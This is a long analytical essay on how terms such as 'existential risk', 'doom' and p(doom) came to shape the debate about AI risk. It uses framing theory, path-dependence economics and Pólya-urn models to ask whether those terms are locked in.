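# How early words and images shaped the debate about AI risk, and whether they got locked in

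## What a framing is, and what it means for one to get locked in

The debate about AI risk is the public argument over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do severe harm, to whom, and what governments and companies should do about it. People on all sides use a small set of words and pictures. Some speak of "existential risk", meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential, and others of "doom". Picture editors use the robot from the Terminator films. Lawmakers write rules for "frontier AI", meaning the most capable current models. Critics contrast all of this with the "present harms" that AI already causes, such as discrimination and fraud.

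Several of these expressions are older than ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022 and that brought the subject to a mass audience. A common complaint is that the writers and organisations who warned about AI before then chose the vocabulary, half by accident, and that everyone since has had to keep using it. The complaint combines a claim about language, that the words shape what people think the problem is, with a claim about history, that the early choice is now hard to change. Communication scholars have studied the first kind of claim and economists the second, mostly without considering AI.

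### Framings, labels, metaphors and arguments

The sociologist Erving Goffman popularised the idea of a frame with his 1974 book *Frame Analysis*. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) summarises Goffman's frames as schemas of interpretation that people use to give meaning to events and organise their experience. For example, someone who walks in on two men wrestling has to work out whether it is a fight, a game or a rehearsal before the rest of the scene makes sense.

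A narrower definition is more useful for political talk. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, complained that scholars used the word casually. He proposed that to frame is to select some aspects of reality and make them more noticeable or memorable, to promote a particular interpretation. In a full framing, the speaker defines a problem, names its cause, passes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war framing in American foreign news, in which a civil war abroad was the problem, communist rebels were its cause, their atheistic aggression was the moral wrong, and American support for the other side was the remedy.

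Some of the evidence that framing matters comes from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells. They described a disease that would kill 600 people and asked participants which of two programmes to adopt. When they described the options as saving 200 people for certain or taking a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When they described the same options as deaths (400 for certain, or a two-thirds chance of 600), only 22 per cent did. The participants were making a single choice about an invented disease and saw only one description of the options. Someone who has followed a subject for years is probably harder to sway, and Entman himself expects framings to affect many people but not everybody.

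Take a plain report about AI: a company released a new model before outside testers had finished examining it. Three writers could accept every word of that and still write:

- "A company has moved a step closer to a machine nobody can control, and it did not wait for the people checking the brakes."
- "A company has put a half-tested product in front of millions, and the customers it misjudges or cheats will pay for the hurry."
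- "A company has kept its country ahead of foreign rivals instead of letting paperwork hold up its new model."

The writer worried about control sees a threat to everybody and would probably want the release stopped. The writer worried about customers blames the same company, but for injuries to particular people, and would want audits and compensation. The writer worried about rivals sees the delay as the problem and the testers as its cause.

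A framing differs from a label, which is just a name for something. An editor could change "company" to "developer" in all three sentences without changing the framings. A framing also differs from a metaphor, which describes one thing as another. If "safety checks" replaced the brakes, the worry about control would remain. An argument offers reasons for a conclusion, while a framing affects which arguments sound relevant. For example, "Testers found serious faults in earlier models, so skipping the tests is dangerous" is an argument that the writer worried about control and the writer worried about customers could use equally well.

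The categories overlap because a single label can convey a whole framing. Entman cites the sociologist William Gamson on "affirmative action" as an example. Once most people accept such a term, a speaker who uses a different one risks losing credibility or puzzling the audience. Entman also warns that readers bring their own habits of thought, so finding a framing in a text does not show that it influenced anyone. Counting how often newspapers print "existential risk" therefore does not show whether the phrase affected what readers think.

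People still disagree about how to frame AI. Anthis and colleagues used computer models to identify the topics in 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million Twitter posts, and held 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They found disagreement over how developers should build AI, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down. They also point out that people in a young field have few ready-made framings and borrow from neighbouring technologies or from broad ideas such as fairness. People who speak early in such a field have unusual room to set the terms of debate. Whether those terms last is a separate question, and the theory about it comes from work on typewriters.

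### Why early choices can stick

The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why computer keyboards still have QWERTY along the top row. In the 1860s Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, built a typewriter whose typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so he rearranged the keys to reduce the jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. By the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 machines with this layout, a small lead, and rival machines without typebars appeared. Some had a home row whose ten letters can spell more than 70 per cent of English words. But typists developed touch typing on Remington's layout in the late 1880s, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

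David gives three conditions for this. First, typists and machines had to match. Second, the system got cheaper as it spread, because each new QWERTY typist made a QWERTY machine more useful to employers, and each new machine gave the next student a reason to learn QWERTY. Third, trained typists could not easily unlearn the layout, whereas manufacturers could easily move the keys, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. Writers are in a similar position to the manufacturers, since they can change their vocabulary in an afternoon but nobody can retrain their readers that fast.

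David calls such a sequence path-dependent, meaning that remote events, some of them accidents, have an important influence on the outcome. This can lead to lock-in, where an early choice persists because it has become hard to change, even if a better option exists.

The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the general theory of lock-in. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he studied choices with increasing returns, where an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it. He imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they mix, but once one side gets far enough ahead by luck, everyone joins it. An observer could not have predicted which side would win, and small events such as a dog in the road may have decided it. The winning side need not be the better one, and a modest reward for switching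 would now persuade nobody.

Arthur's model also covers people who, unlike drivers choosing a side of the road, prefer one option. Suppose a writer rates "catastrophic risk" five points better than "existential risk" as a term, but gains a tenth of a point from using the more popular term for each earlier writer in its lead. Once "existential risk" leads by more than 50 writers, she uses it despite her preference. If other writers who share her preference gain as much from using the popular term, they do the same, and the lead only grows. Arthur (1989) adds in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that expectations about what later people will choose can make this worse.

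Political scientists took up the idea, often loosely. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, found that many of them meant only that the past matters. He prefers a narrower meaning, in which each step in one direction makes another step in the same direction more likely, because the cost of leaving the path rises. That is self-reinforcement. Pierson takes from Arthur four things that produce it, and all of them have plausible counterparts in a public debate:

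- Set-up costs: somebody has already written the books and named the institutes.
- Learning: people get better at using the vocabulary they have.
- Coordination: a shared term is worth more than a private one.
- Expectations: speakers back the term they think will win.

Pierson also thinks that whole outlooks are path-dependent. He argues that people filter news through the "mental maps" they already hold, and that politics has no prices or bankruptcies to penalise people whose maps are wrong. He draws on psychology and organisation theory and did not measure vocabulary, so his argument is only a reason to look for lock-in in the AI debate.

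Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, objects that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to matter. A constraint can also make history matter, because choosing one thing takes up room that another would need. If a newspaper has space for only one AI story on its front page, the framing in that story gets an advantage, even if nobody gains by copying it.

The most serious objection is that persistence alone doesn't prove anyone made an avoidable error. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis point out that some choices persist harmlessly, as when a man parts his hair on the left by whim and then does so for life. In other cases people choose as well as they can and later learn that something else would have been better, which is regrettable but unavoidable. Path dependence is an avoidable error only when people fail to take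 a better option that was within reach and that they knew about or could have found out about. Liebowitz and Margolis think such cases are rare in markets, since anyone who spots the better option can profit by organising the switch.

They also challenged the typewriter story itself. David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which a rival keyboard, designed by August Dvorak, repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) recounts how Liebowitz and Margolis found the study in a farmhouse attic in Vermont. Fourteen typists had retrained on Dvorak's layout and eighteen on QWERTY. The experimenters compared the first and last test scores for the Dvorak group, but averaged the first four tests and the last four for the QWERTY group. Averaging the first four tests was enough by itself to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. According to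 a professor who later tested the keyboards for the government, Lieutenant Commander Dvorak, who owned the patent, ran the experiment.

That badly undermines the Navy study, and with it the evidence that the world got stuck with something worse, but it leaves David's account of how the layout spread mostly intact. David, in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, answers that the policy implications of path dependence are subtler than critics presume. Pierson replies that politics does less than markets to correct mistakes. This reply is more relevant to framings, because nobody can patent a better way of talking about AI and profit when others adopt it.

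### An urn of speakers

David and Pierson both illustrate the process with a Pólya urn, which holds coloured balls. It is a good model of people copying one another's words. For AI risk, the urn would start with one red ball for one framing and one black ball for another. Each new speaker draws a ball at random, talks in the framing of that colour, and returns the ball with another of the same colour. Each framing's chance of being picked therefore equals its current share of the balls.

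The chance that the first three speakers go red, red, black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. The other two orders with two reds and one black are equally likely, so the chance of exactly two reds is 1/4. The chance of three reds is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, which is also 1/4. Mailler (2023), in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn*, gives the general result that after *n* speakers, each of the *n* + 1 possible numbers of reds has probability 1/(*n* + 1). In the long run the red share settles down, and every final share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. Neither framing is better in this model, yet one run may end at 90 per cent red and the next at 20.

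An early lead makes a lasting majority more likely. Mailler shows that if an urn starts with *a* red and *b* black balls, the final share of red follows a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution. With three red balls and one black at the start, the density is 3*x*², so red finishes below half with probability (1/2)³, or 0.125, and keeps its majority with probability 0.875. Biologists would call this a founder effect, a lasting trait of a population that comes from the few individuals who started it. In a community of people, the trait comes from the habits or interests of the first members.

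Timing matters for anyone who wants to change the outcome. If the urn holds 15 red balls and 5 black, a campaign that adds ten black balls makes the count 15:15 and cuts red's chance of a lasting majority from about 99 per cent to 50. If the urn has already reached 1500:500, the same campaign only lowers red's share from 75 per cent to about 74.6.

Speakers might instead ignore the urn and choose on merit, each with a 60 per cent chance of judging the black framing better, whatever others have said. Page would call this an independent process. From 15:5, black catches up after 50 speakers on average, and the red share drifts down towards 40 per cent. From 1500:500, black takes an average of 5,000 speakers to catch up. The head start disappears in both cases, but an observer who looked too early could easily mistake the delay for lock-in.

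An early lead can also fade despite copying. In another kind of urn that Mailler describes, every draw adds balls of both colours, and the shares approach the same limit whether the urn began with one ball of each colour or with a million to one. A debate in which every mention of existential risk provokes somebody to mention present harms might behave a little like that. But if the more common colour is added more often than its share would predict, David notes, one colour eventually fills nearly the whole urn. The simple urn is therefore one of several possibilities, and its percentages are not forecasts about AI.

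A graph of how often people used "existential risk" each year cannot, by itself, show whether the term spread because it was good or because it was lucky. Mailler explains that a second process produces the same histories as the 1:1 urn, with the same probabilities. In this process, every speaker chooses red with the same fixed probability, a number between 0 and 1 drawn at random at the start. Nobody copies anyone, and the fixed number could stand for the framing's merit. *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* (2023) contains a more general proof that for any model in which talent explains success over time, there is a path-dependent model with the same predictions, and vice versa.

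### Four tests for lock-in

Other kinds of evidence can help, and the theory suggests what to ask of any framing in the AI debate.

1. Was another framing available? Somebody at the time must have used or proposed an alternative that others could have taken up.
2. Did the early framing have a head start? Dated texts, and records of who had money and publicity when few others were talking, can usually answer this.
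3. Did something reinforce it? There has to be a mechanism by which each use made the next more likely. Entman describes one from the months before the 1991 Gulf War, when American news organisations treated negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait as outside the debate. The idea got little publicity, so it won few supporters, so politicians felt no pressure to discuss it.
4. Was reversal costly? People who tried to switch should have paid for it, in lost readers or credibility, or in laws and organisations that somebody had to rename.

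Careless claims that a framing is locked in are most likely to fail the test of how hard it would be to drop. If speakers could drop a framing without losing anything but keep using it, they probably like it.

People may like a framing because it is accurate. They have said for decades that smoking causes cancer because it does, and a term for an AI danger could last for the same reason. If a framing lasts because it is accurate, people who never met its early advocates should arrive at it independently, and its use should rise and fall with the evidence. If it is locked in, some speakers should say they dislike a term but use it anyway because their audience knows no other. A framing can be both accurate and hard to change. Anyone who calls the lock-in a mistake also has to meet Liebowitz and Margolis's standard by naming a better framing that people could have known about and adopted.

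### Chronology

- 2002: The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes his definition of existential risk.
- 2014: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* takes the case for AI as such a risk to general readers.
- 2023: AI researchers and company heads sign a one-sentence statement on extinction risk, and Britain hosts a summit on "frontier AI".
- 2025: California passes a safety law with "frontier" in its title, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
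- 2026: Anthis and colleagues publish their study of how people frame AI, with the choice between speeding up and slowing down among the main disputes.

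## "Existential risk": what the term covers and how it spread

In April 2001 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a talk in Palo Alto, California, to members of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology (engineering matter at the scale of atoms). He then expanded the talk into the paper that introduced the term "existential risk". In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a notice to the institute's readers, he wrote of "what I call 'existential risks'" and wondered whether the institute might turn the text into a white paper.

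AI was only one of the sudden disasters on Bostrom's list, which he ranked roughly by how likely he thought they were to wipe out intelligent life. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second. The third was the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off, and the fourth was a badly programmed superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than any human. Bostrom even wanted superintelligence to arrive early, because it could help with the other dangers, so the term did not start out as an argument for slowing AI down.

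### What the definition covers

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal risk that the owner can endure. A genocide is local, and terminal for its victims. An existential risk is global and terminal, with an outcome that would either annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

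That "or" joins two quite different things, extinction and lost potential. In the case of lost potential, people or their descendants survive, but the future stays far worse than it could have been. Bostrom described four classes of existential risk, and only bangs are straightforwardly about extinction:

- Bangs: intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster.
- Crunches: humanity survives but never develops into "posthumanity", roughly a civilisation of beings with much greater abilities than ours.
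- Shrieks: posthumanity arrives, but achieves very little of what was possible and desirable.
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses the things we value.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept both halves of the definition but replaced the classes with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. He built these around "technological maturity", a state in which a civilisation has nearly as much economic productivity and control over nature as is feasible. Humanity might die out before reaching maturity, survive without ever reaching it, reach it in a hopelessly flawed way, or reach it with good prospects and later ruin them. Deciding what counts as flawed takes a value judgement, and Bostrom concedes that existential risk is "in part an evaluative notion".

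Both papers contain a rule of thumb that Bostrom calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. To support it in 2013, he assumed that the Earth can sustain a billion people at a time for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about 100 years each. Lowering the probability of catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸), a change too small for anyone to measure, would then be worth 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million.

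The calculation works only if future lives count as much as present ones and their value can be added together. Someone who rejects those assumptions can still use "existential risk" as a name for a set of disasters, but needs another reason to prioritize preventing them over nearly everything else.

### Three hard cases

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that if a Nazi-style Reich took over the world for ten years, it would be horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. A stable regime that permanently blocked most of what people could have achieved would be an existential catastrophe, even if it killed nobody. People living under a global dictatorship could not know how long it would last, so they could not tell whether it was an existential catastrophe.

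Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed a way round this in 2015, as Beard and Torres (2024) recount in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field. They defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a free future is worth 100 units and a permanent dictatorship is worth nothing. If freedom had seemed secure, and a new regime takes over with a one-in-ten chance of ever falling, expected value drops from 100 to 10 on the day of the takeover. The takeover is therefore an existential catastrophe from that day, even if the regime later falls.

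A pandemic that killed 90 per cent of humanity, more than seven billion people, would not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition if the survivors rebuilt over a few centuries. He follows the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to think that the biggest difference was between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the war that kills everyone would end human history.

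It follows that a plague that kills seven billion people ranks below a permanent stagnation that kills no one. People who find that unacceptable can use the term "global catastrophic risk" instead. Beard and Torres quote one definition that sets the threshold at about 10 per cent of the world's population dying.

A slow loss of human control is harder to classify. In this scenario, people hand one decision after another to machines until they can't take those decisions back. Bostrom covered something similar under whimpers. He imagined digital minds competing for resources. Those that spent effort on play or other unproductive hobbies would lose ground to those that only competed. Everything we value might eventually disappear, with no single day on which the disaster happened.

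But Bostrom's definition concerns intelligent life from Earth, which can include machines, so whether the handover counts depends on what the machines are like. One of his 2013 examples of a catastrophe is a rich and capable civilisation of machines that feel nothing. If the machines led happy lives, the answer would be much less clear.

In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) turned this into a counterexample in which someone uploads the mind of a religious extremist to a computer and its copies become superintelligent. The copies kill every human, then colonise space and flourish. Intelligent life has neither died out nor lost its potential, so the 2002 definition doesn't count this as an existential catastrophe, although Bostrom clearly does.

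Torres found that people more often used the term to mean the extinction of our species, as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge did on its website. That meaning has the opposite problem, because it includes outcomes that nobody would have reason to object to. *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, for example, if humans evolved over millions of years into a wiser and kinder species. By 2015, specialists were already using the term for two different ideas.

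### Three waves of research

Beard and Torres date the field of existential risk studies from Bostrom's 2002 paper and divide its history up to 2020 into three waves. They warn against treating the waves as rival schools, since many researchers moved between them and no wave replaced the one before. Beard and Torres belong to the third wave, so they aren't neutral about the first two.

The first wave rested on two philosophical views. Transhumanists think people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Total utilitarians think an act is right if it increases total well-being, so for them creating more happy people is a gain. These views explain why a paper about disasters put a failure to become posthuman alongside extinction. Bostrom listed "technological arrest", in which the transition to posthumanity proves too difficult and never happens, as a kind of crunch. On that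 reasoning, a world that banned advanced AI forever and lived contentedly might have suffered an existential catastrophe, a conclusion that few of the people who now use the term to argue for a ban would accept.

The second wave came with effective altruism, a movement that grew after 2009 among people trying to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. They dropped the commitment to transhumanism but still wanted to maximise value. They added longtermism, the view that shaping the far future matters enormously because most people who will ever live may live then. They chose causes by asking how important, neglected and tractable each one was. AI risk ranked high by these criteria, partly because few people were working on it.

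Effective altruists also brought money. According to Beard and Torres, they supported existing groups such as Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and helped found new ones, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. This support probably did more to spread the term than any refinement of its definition.

Researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy started the third wave. Many of them rejected the idea that the aim is to maximise future value, and they wrote less about what humanity might become. They also studied why societies are vulnerable. Earlier writers had usually traced the effects of a single cause, such as an asteroid or a machine. In 2018 Shahar Avin and colleagues in Cambridge instead asked which critical system fails, what spreads the failure around the world, and why people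 do not prevent or contain it. A regional famine, for example, threatens humanity only if something spreads it beyond the region.

Researchers in the third wave also used more varied terms. Some kept Bostrom's definition, but others wrote about "human extinction", "civilisation collapse" or global catastrophic risk instead, even though Bostrom's term had given their field its name.

### Whose idea of potential?

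Beard and Torres think the first wave's values limited its appeal. Few people are transhumanists or total utilitarians, and members of the public who hear that the aim is to create something like 10⁴⁶ future people will probably conclude the field is absurd. Even some utilitarians disagree with the total view. The philosopher Jan Narveson, for example, wanted to make people happy but was neutral about creating more happy people.

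Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp took the complaint further in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the dominant approach ties the study of extinction to a moral outlook unrepresentative of humanity. They wanted researchers to separate the question of how humanity might die out from the question of which futures are worth having.

Bostrom had already replied to this kind of objection in 2013, arguing that people with very different values have reasons to prevent existential catastrophes. The philosopher Robert Adams saw humanity's future as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty. Others might feel a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them, or think that God would be displeased if we destroyed his creation. Most living people would plausibly favour prevention too, if they thought it over.

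The reply is convincing for extinction, because every mainstream ethical theory seems to condemn killing eight billion people, as Beard and Torres agree. It is less convincing for lost potential. Adams's project includes justice, knowledge and art, and a peaceful society could pursue all of them for a million years without coming near technological maturity. Torres points out that an anarcho-primitivist might think humanity would fulfil its potential by going back to hunting and gathering. Bostrom correctly answers that some cases are uncontroversial, such as a few people living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while useful technology goes unused, but this doesn't settle the harder cases.

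### Sudden and gradual disasters

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, objects that most writers on AI have pictured only a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent AI does something abrupt and irreversible. The usual example is Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible and which uses people as raw material. Kasirzadeh also quotes Ord, who thinks of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". The other type is an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which smaller harms from AI weaken society over many years until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

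She illustrates this with a story set in 2035. Fake videos have become so convincing that people no longer trust the news. Criminals hack household devices and link them into networks that attack infrastructure, governments watch everybody, and trading algorithms make markets fragile. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments with crises at home can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, though no single AI system was aiming for any of this.

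Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed. This explains how a collapse could reach everywhere, but not why it would last forever. Bostrom thinks a collapsed civilisation might well rebuild, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to say what would stop it, and Kasirzadeh doesn't do so in her story.

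She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that the complexity makes her model more realistic, and she proposes computer simulations to test it. Until somebody runs them, her scenario is only a story, like that of the paper clip machine.

Her criticism applies more to how people use the term than to its definition. Bostrom's whimpers are gradual by definition, and in 2013 he complained that most discussion had dealt only with extinction. Ord's gloss is narrower than the definition it explains. Someone who learned the term from the paper clip story could easily miss that it also covers slow decline.

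### What 81 papers took for granted

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, looked for unstated assumptions in writing on AI and existential risk. In September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that mentioned AI together with terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" or "rogue AI". The search found 188 papers, not counting duplicates. They kept 110 of these after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the full texts. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81.

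Bareis and colleagues found that many papers define AI by comparison with humans, often through tests or games in which a machine competes with people. A considerable proportion link the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Many give figures about the future. One argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and another proposes 5 per cent as a minimum acceptable level of risk. They think that such figures make guesses seem precise.

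Their most striking finding is that hardly any of the papers discuss the chips, money, data centres or political conditions on which AI depends, or who owns the companies. The papers treat AI as something that grows more capable by itself. One of the few exceptions compares an AI out of control with a market economy that manipulates people in pursuit of returns on capital.

Bareis and colleagues mostly write "many" or "almost no" instead of giving counts, so a reader can't tell whether 30 or 60 of the 81 papers they reviewed rely on consciousness. They admit that their databases miss some scientific views, and they cite an earlier review which found that blogs, books and other work without peer review dominate the debate. Their search, which was limited to journals, is therefore a poor guide to the strongest arguments. It also ended in September 2024, so none of the papers could discuss the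 AI systems of 2025 or 2026.

A bigger problem is that the best-known argument doesn't need the assumption they criticise most, that the machine can feel or is aware of itself. In Bostrom's 2002 example, somebody asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The complaint about chips and money is stronger. A claim that AI will escape control by a certain date depends on how fast companies can build and pay for it, so an author who gives a date ought to discuss that.

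### From "existential" to "extinction"

In 2023 the best-known public warning about AI left out lost potential, the half of the definition that had always needed the most philosophical argument. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and asking whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. The warning that left out lost potential came in May, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories wanted the world to treat reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. They included the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

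The sentence does not contain the word "existential", and signers did not have to accept transhumanism, longtermism or any theory of human potential. It is also only a partial framing in Entman's sense, because it states a problem but assigns no blame, and the only remedy it offers is to give the problem priority. This made it easy for the head of an AI company to sign beside people who wanted his company to stop. Read literally, though, the sentence does not cover a permanent dictatorship, or a slow loss of control that leaves people alive.

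Specialists kept the wider meaning. *Existential risk*, an entry by Bloom, Pace and colleagues on a website for AI safety researchers, still gives Bostrom's 2002 definition and mentions permanent global totalitarianism alongside extinction. But even among scholars, the emphasis had shifted towards extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, separates extinction from the rest of existential risk, which includes collapse without recovery and "some more esoteric dystopian scenarios". Bostrom considered those dystopias comparably serious to extinction.

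The language of extinction then reached people with political power. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's warning in a speech to the European Parliament. By November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, had published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could even threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

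The spread from San Francisco to Brussels and Beijing is poor evidence that people reached the same conclusion independently. Von der Leyen was repeating the statement, and Chinese researchers had signed it, so it may also have influenced the essay in *Qiushi*. Older texts are better evidence, and they show that the worry didn't depend on Bostrom's term. Kasirzadeh notes that the novelist Samuel Butler wrote about machines dominating humanity in 1863, and that the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised similar worries in 1950 and 1960.

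### Influence or lock-in?

Bareis and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the narrative of catastrophic AI is "creating political lock-in effects". The claim comes in their introduction, and their review of 81 papers does not test it. They support it with a handful of political events:

- Von der Leyen's speech.
- The appointment of Bengio in October 2024 to chair a working group on the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI.
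- A Californian bill, SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft and which would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harms.
- The ties of Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen to Donald Trump and his vice president, JD Vance.

The first three examples show that people worried about extinction had influence, but none shows that changing course would be hard. A politician can leave a line out of her next speech, and a working group ends when it has written its code. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California bill in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with lock-in.

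The last example is odd because it credits Andreessen and Vance with moving existential risk to the centre of American policy. Andreessen included existential risk among the ideas he attacked in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

The term itself does somewhat better on the four tests. Alternatives existed. The philosopher John Somerville was campaigning against nuclear "omnicide" in 1983, John Leslie published a book on the science and ethics of human extinction in 1996, and Bostrom himself co-edited a volume called *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008. The term also had a head start because so little had been written on the subject. Bostrom joked in 2002 that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks, and in a literature that small, one widely read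 paper could set the vocabulary for nearly everyone who came later.

Several things then reinforced it. Effective altruists paid for institutes and research posts, at least one institute put the term in its name, and newcomers learned the 2002 definition from reference pages like the one by Bloom and colleagues. Beard and Torres add that some researchers may have kept their criticisms quiet for fear that funding would go elsewhere. If so, this would be the kind of mechanism Pierson describes, because people who depend on a field's funding have a reason to keep using its terms.

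The weakest part of the case for lock-in is the claim that "existential risk" is hard to replace. The Center for AI Safety wrote the most widely quoted sentence on the subject without the term, and gained signatories by leaving it out. Lawmakers mostly write "catastrophic risk". Even Avin and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, called their subject "global catastrophic risk" in 2018, and the centre did not have to change its name.

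## "Doom", p(doom) and "doomer"

Researchers who write "existential risk" in their papers often say "doom" in conversation. They call the probability of doom p(doom), using *p*, the usual mathematical symbol for probability. Someone with a p(doom) of 20 per cent thinks there is a one-in-five chance that AI leads to a disaster. A "doomer" is someone who expects or fears that disaster, and people mostly use the word as an insult.

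### A sceptic's abbreviation

Tim Tyler, a regular commenter on the forum LessWrong, is the first person known to have written p(doom), and he thought that the people warning about AI were exaggerating. He says he started using the term in about 2009, and an example survives from a 2010 argument about the Singularity Institute, a charity that was raising money to prevent an AI catastrophe and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Tyler wrote that anyone who wanted to know p(DOOM) should think twice before consulting a "DOOM-mongering organisation". Other users voted the comment down to minus four.

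Tyler argued that incentives would lead such an organisation to promote a high number even if everybody who worked there was sincere. Its founders tend to be the people with the highest estimates of the danger. The organisation then wants to grow, and donors give more when they think the danger is greater. In a related exchange, he remarked that comparing people's estimates of success was pointless unless they meant the same thing by "success". The same complaint about "doom" became common more than a decade later.

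Early advocates were already estimating the odds of doom without Tyler's abbreviation. In an online discussion that also involved the novelist Greg Egan, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute, put the odds of badly made AI wiping us out at more than 10 per cent. He added that if the odds were under 1 per cent, he would drop AI and worry about other dangers first. He was using the number to choose between causes, so a rough estimate was good enough.

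The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used p(doom) in a published conversation in late 2021. Nobody seems to know how the term got from Tyler to Shah, who may have come up with it independently, as anyone familiar with the notation could have. According to the Wikipedia article *P(doom)*, the term was an inside joke among AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton began to warn about AI. The *New York Times* ran an article about the term that December. By March 2024 the joke was familiar enough for a *New Yorker* headline, *O.K., DOOMER*, on a piece about Katja Grace, a researcher whose dinner guests asked one another for their p(doom). The same year an Australian rock band named its record label p(doom) Records.

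### One forecaster, five answers

A hypothetical forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, arrives this century, and a 50 per cent chance that it arrives by 2035. If it does arrive, she sees a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, whatever the date, and a 50 per cent chance that a catastrophe would kill everyone. For simplicity, any catastrophe in this example would follow AGI within months, and AI could not cause one without AGI.

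| What the questioner means by p(doom) | Calculation | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, if AGI arrives | none needed | 25% |
| Catastrophe this century | 0.8 × 0.25 | 20% |
| Catastrophe by 2035 | 0.5 × 0.25 | 12.5% |
| Extinction this century | 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 | 10% |
| Extinction by 2035 | 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 | 6.25% |

She could honestly give any of these answers, and the highest is four times the lowest. They also depend on how quickly she expects a catastrophe to follow AGI. If she thought it would take 20 years to develop, both answers for 2035 would drop to zero, while the answers for the century would fall much less.

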